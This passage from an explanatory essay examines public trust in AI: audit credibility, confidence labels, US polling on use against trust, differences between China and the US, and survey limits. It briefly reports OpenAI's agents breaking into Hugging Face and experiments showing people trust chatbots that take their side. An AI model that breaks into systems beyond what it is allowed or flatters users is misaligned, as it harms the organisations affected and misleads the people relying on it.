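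People seem to care who issues a label for AI. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports interviews in which the most popular proposal was for an unbiased third party to award the labels. One interviewee wanted a central authority so that companies could not invent their own. Another thought a label would create trust because professionals had approved the system. These are opinions about a hypothetical label, and people who say they want one may still ignore it when they see it on an app.

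*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) argues that audits can contribute to trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has meaningful consequences. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but researchers could test it by describing the same medical chatbot to several groups and varying whether the company or a regulator chose the auditor, and whether a failed audit would take the chatbot off the market. If the argument is correct, an audit by an unknown firm with no power to change anything should have little effect on trust.

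Such an experiment should include chatbots that have failed their audits. If every participant read about a chatbot that passed, the researchers might find that audits increased trust but could not tell whether they made people more discerning. The experiment should also measure behaviour as well as stated trust, because a certificate might influence only one of them. The full title of *Formal verification for robo-advisors* raises the possibility that mathematical proof that software meets its specification could be irrelevant to stated trust but decisive for how people invest.

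People could trust audits less if auditors hand more of their work to AI. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) asked 1,036 US adults, from 29 July to 10 August 2026, how likely they were to consider information factual if it had various characteristics. Only 9 per cent chose the top category for information verified by an AI bot or agent, compared with 60 per cent for information based in data, the highest-rated characteristic. The public might therefore doubt an audit if it learned that an AI had done most of the analysis, as in the Hugging Face investigation, even if people had checked the results carefully.

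### Revealing a failure

A company that allows outside checks risks people learning about its failures. The experiment with the snake plant and labetalol suggests how they might react. Among participants who had seen an indication of confidence, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points on the five-point scale when they learned the answer was right, and fell by 1.42 points when they learned it was wrong. Everett and colleagues also report that people quickly lose trust in an algorithm when they see it make mistakes, especially on tasks they think are easy.

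Trust fell most when the chatbot gave a wrong answer with high confidence. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that chatbots should be conservative in stating their confidence. One interviewee said she took a low-confidence label as a sign that the company was at least trying to be open. However, the fall may have been larger because participants who saw high confidence trusted the chatbot more to begin with, so their trust had further to fall to reach the same low level.

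Learning about one wrong answer also differs from reading a company's report on its failures. Participants had seen only one answer, so the error was their only evidence about the chatbot. A report of 12 errors in 1,000 tests would show customers how often the chatbot failed. Customers might also respect the company's honesty, particularly if it explained how it had fixed the problem. The experiment can't show whether that respect would offset any trust lost over the failures.

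Losing trust may be the right response. If our patient trusted her chatbot about every pair of drugs, and then learned that it was wrong about 41 per cent of rare combinations, she should trust it less about those.

### More use, little change in trust

Surveys measure trust in different things, so comparing them may not show whether public trust rises as checks improve. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026), a question from 13 November, concerns the people who run the companies. The same person might answer quite differently if asked about the information that chatbots provide.

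Quinnipiac University asked US adults about that information in two telephone polls a year apart. The first, on 3–7 April 2025, had 1,562 respondents and a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points, according to The Hill. Quinnipiac published the results of the second on 30 March 2026. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* gives that poll's sample as 1,397 and its margin of error as 3.3 points. The table combines that article's figures with those of Quinnipiac University (2025) on trust and Quinnipiac University (2026) on transparency and regulation.

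| Share of US adults who | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools for research | 37% | 51% |
| Have never used AI tools | 33% | 27% |
| Trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time | 22% | 21% |
| Think AI does more harm than good in daily life | 44% | 55% |
| Think businesses are doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI | 13% | 12% |
| Think the government is doing enough to regulate AI | 15% | 13% |

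The share of adults using AI for research rose by 14 points to 51 per cent in 2026, while trust hardly changed. Only 21 per cent trusted AI information most of the time, so at least 30 per cent of adults used AI for research without trusting its information most of the time. In 2025 that minimum was 15 per cent.

Other polls also show that use is growing. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of US adults who never used AI for personal activities fell from 51 per cent in April 2025 to 38 per cent that November, when it polled 1,090 people. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* (August 2026) found that 24 per cent of Americans said they used AI tools often, up from 17 per cent the previous autumn. NORC counts more non-users than Quinnipiac because it asks only about personal activities, so people who use AI only at work can count as non-users.

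People can have good reason to use AI that they only partly trust, although Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, called the difference between use and trust a striking contradiction. In 2025, 51 per cent of Americans said they could trust AI information only some of the time, which is a reasonable view of tools that are sometimes wrong. Someone with that view could still use a chatbot to suggest search terms, draft an email or name drugs that she then looks up. Jaiswal's colleague Brian O'Neill said at the time that the figures showed "a healthy amount of skepticism".

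Whether scepticism is healthy depends on what people do with it. A sceptic who checks important answers is better protected than one who reads an AI Overview, doubts it a little and closes the page. The browsing data suggest that closing the page without checking is common for searches in general. But the data cover different people from Quinnipiac's polls, so they don't show how often the sceptics in those polls check.

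### Whose interests AI serves

Quinnipiac also asked whether the people or organisations leading AI development represent respondents' interests. According to The Decoder, 5 per cent of respondents in 2026 said yes and 47 per cent said no. People could also say they didn't know enough to answer. Whether AI leaders represent people's interests is a judgement about their benevolence more than their ability, so tests showing that a chatbot is accurate might not change it. Somebody who thinks a company serves only its shareholders could accept every benchmark score it publishes and still think so.

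Other objections may remain after an accuracy check. In *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, Inie (2024) asked more than 450 people from over 30 countries to choose between pairs of imaginary AI products and explain their choices. She asked separately which product they would trust for themselves and which would give its users better results. One South African woman expected a product to be more accurate because it would use her data, but disliked that it collected them. To reassure her, an auditor would have to check what the company did with her data as well as how accurate the product was.

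Proof of accuracy may not persuade people to rely on AI alone either. When Quinnipiac asked about medical scans, 81 per cent preferred a human doctor and AI together, even if AI had proved more accurate. Another 14 per cent wanted only the doctor and 3 per cent only the AI. Brian O'Neill took this as a sign of distrust, but patients might also want a doctor who can be held responsible for a mistake.

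The low figures for transparency and regulation are easier to connect with checking. In 2026, 76 per cent said businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI, and 74 per cent said the government was not doing enough to regulate it. In the AP-NORC poll, 71 per cent said it was extremely or very important for a source to explain how it gathered its information. Many people therefore say they want the conditions that make checking possible. Getting them might not increase people's trust in AI, because stricter rules could reveal problems they hadn't known about.

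### China and the United States

Comparisons between countries fit poorly with the view that public trust depends on outside scrutiny. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reports on a survey by the public relations firm Edelman, in which trust in technology companies fell by 3 percentage points worldwide going into 2026 but rose in China. Trust was around 30 points lower in the United States than in China, and the difference was even larger for AI companies. *Public Opinion* (Stanford HAI, 2026), an AI Index chapter covering more than 30 countries, reports that agreement with its statements about AI was high in China and Indonesia and low in Japan.

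Outsiders probably know more about the leading American AI companies than the leading Chinese ones. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored lower on average in the 2025 transparency index than the group that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. METR and other evaluators have also examined American companies from the inside. If this kind of scrutiny reliably raised public trust, Americans would be unlikely to trust AI so much less than Chinese people do.

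Scrutiny may lower trust in AI by exposing its failures. Americans can read independent reports of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. People in a country where such reports rarely appear might trust AI more because they hear less about its failures. Jones attributes the rise in China partly to tight control of information and limited press freedom. Some respondents there may also be reluctant to criticise companies their government supports.

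Another possibility is that people in China expect their government to control AI companies. Confidence in the authorities could then produce high trust even where independent auditors have little access, as Knowles and Richards's theory would predict. The surveys don't show which of these explanations is right, and several could be true at once.

The comparison also does not show that Chinese trust is misplaced or that American distrust is justified. That depends on the systems people use and the evidence they have. In a country with good AI and poor scrutiny of it, people's trust could be well placed even if few of them could justify it.

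### What a correlation can show

If a survey in one country finds that people who believe AI is well regulated also trust it more, regulation may have created that trust. It is also possible that people who already trust AI assume someone is regulating it, or that both beliefs come from a general tendency to trust institutions.

For example, imagine 100 people who trust institutions and 100 who don't. In the first group, 80 per cent believe AI is well regulated and 80 per cent trust AI. In the second group, both figures are 20 per cent. Suppose that within each group, people who believe AI is well regulated are no more likely to trust it than the others. In total, 68 of the 100 believers trust AI (64 from the first group and 4 from the second), compared with 32 of the 100 non-believers. The correlation would be strong, even though believing AI is well regulated had no effect on anyone's trust.

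In a passage quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei attributes the public's negative view of AI to a decades-old distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry. The Edelman survey fits this explanation, since trust fell in nearly every type of institution it covered. Amodei thinks AI companies will win trust by delivering benefits such as cures for cancer, not by advertising. His explanation may be right, though Anthropic would benefit if people accepted that the distrust began long before the company existed.

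Even then, checks would have a role. If a company announced a cure that didn't work, patients would need regulators and independent trials to find that out. General distrust also makes a company's own word less persuasive, which gives it more reason to let outsiders check its claims. But this may not help much if people distrust the outsiders too, as some of those who distrust governments presumably would.

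Better evidence could come from changes that affect some places before others. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. If trust in AI later rose in the EU but not in similar countries nearby, enforcement would be a plausible cause. Researchers would have to rule out other events, such as a scandal in one country or a popular new product. They would also need to find out whether the public had noticed the change, because a fine can improve a company's conduct without affecting its reputation if nobody hears about it.

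### Trust in words and in actions

What people say about trust can differ from how they act. In the AP-NORC poll, only 21 per cent considered it extremely or very important for a source to include information they agree with, and 49 per cent said it was not important. Yet in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people put more trust in chatbots that took their side. Respondents may have answered sincerely without realising how much agreement influences them.

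How much people use AI is not a good measure of how much they trust it, though the two sometimes go together. Stanford HAI finds that India and Nigeria rank highest for both trust in AI and intentional use of it at work, while Germany, Slovakia and the Czech Republic are comparatively low on both. But in the United States, use rose sharply in a year without any rise in trust. People may start using AI because their employer provides it or because it saves time, and Google shows AI Overviews to people who only asked for a web search.

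Some laboratory measures of behaviour also have problems. Everett and colleagues discuss the *trust game*, in which one player sends money to another, who decides how much to return. Researchers have put an AI in the second player's position and treated the amount sent as a measure of trust. But an AI is unlikely to value money as people do, so players may send more because they think it has no reason to keep any. Researchers can also measure whether people change their minds after an AI's advice, although some would call that persuasion rather than trust.

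For a medical chatbot, observing what people do with right and wrong answers would be more useful than a survey. Researchers could give volunteers imaginary prescriptions and a chatbot that is sometimes wrong, then record when they follow its advice, open a source or call a pharmacist. They could run the test with and without a certificate. A survey would miss the certificate's most important effect if it halved calls to the pharmacist without changing how much volunteers said they trusted the chatbot.
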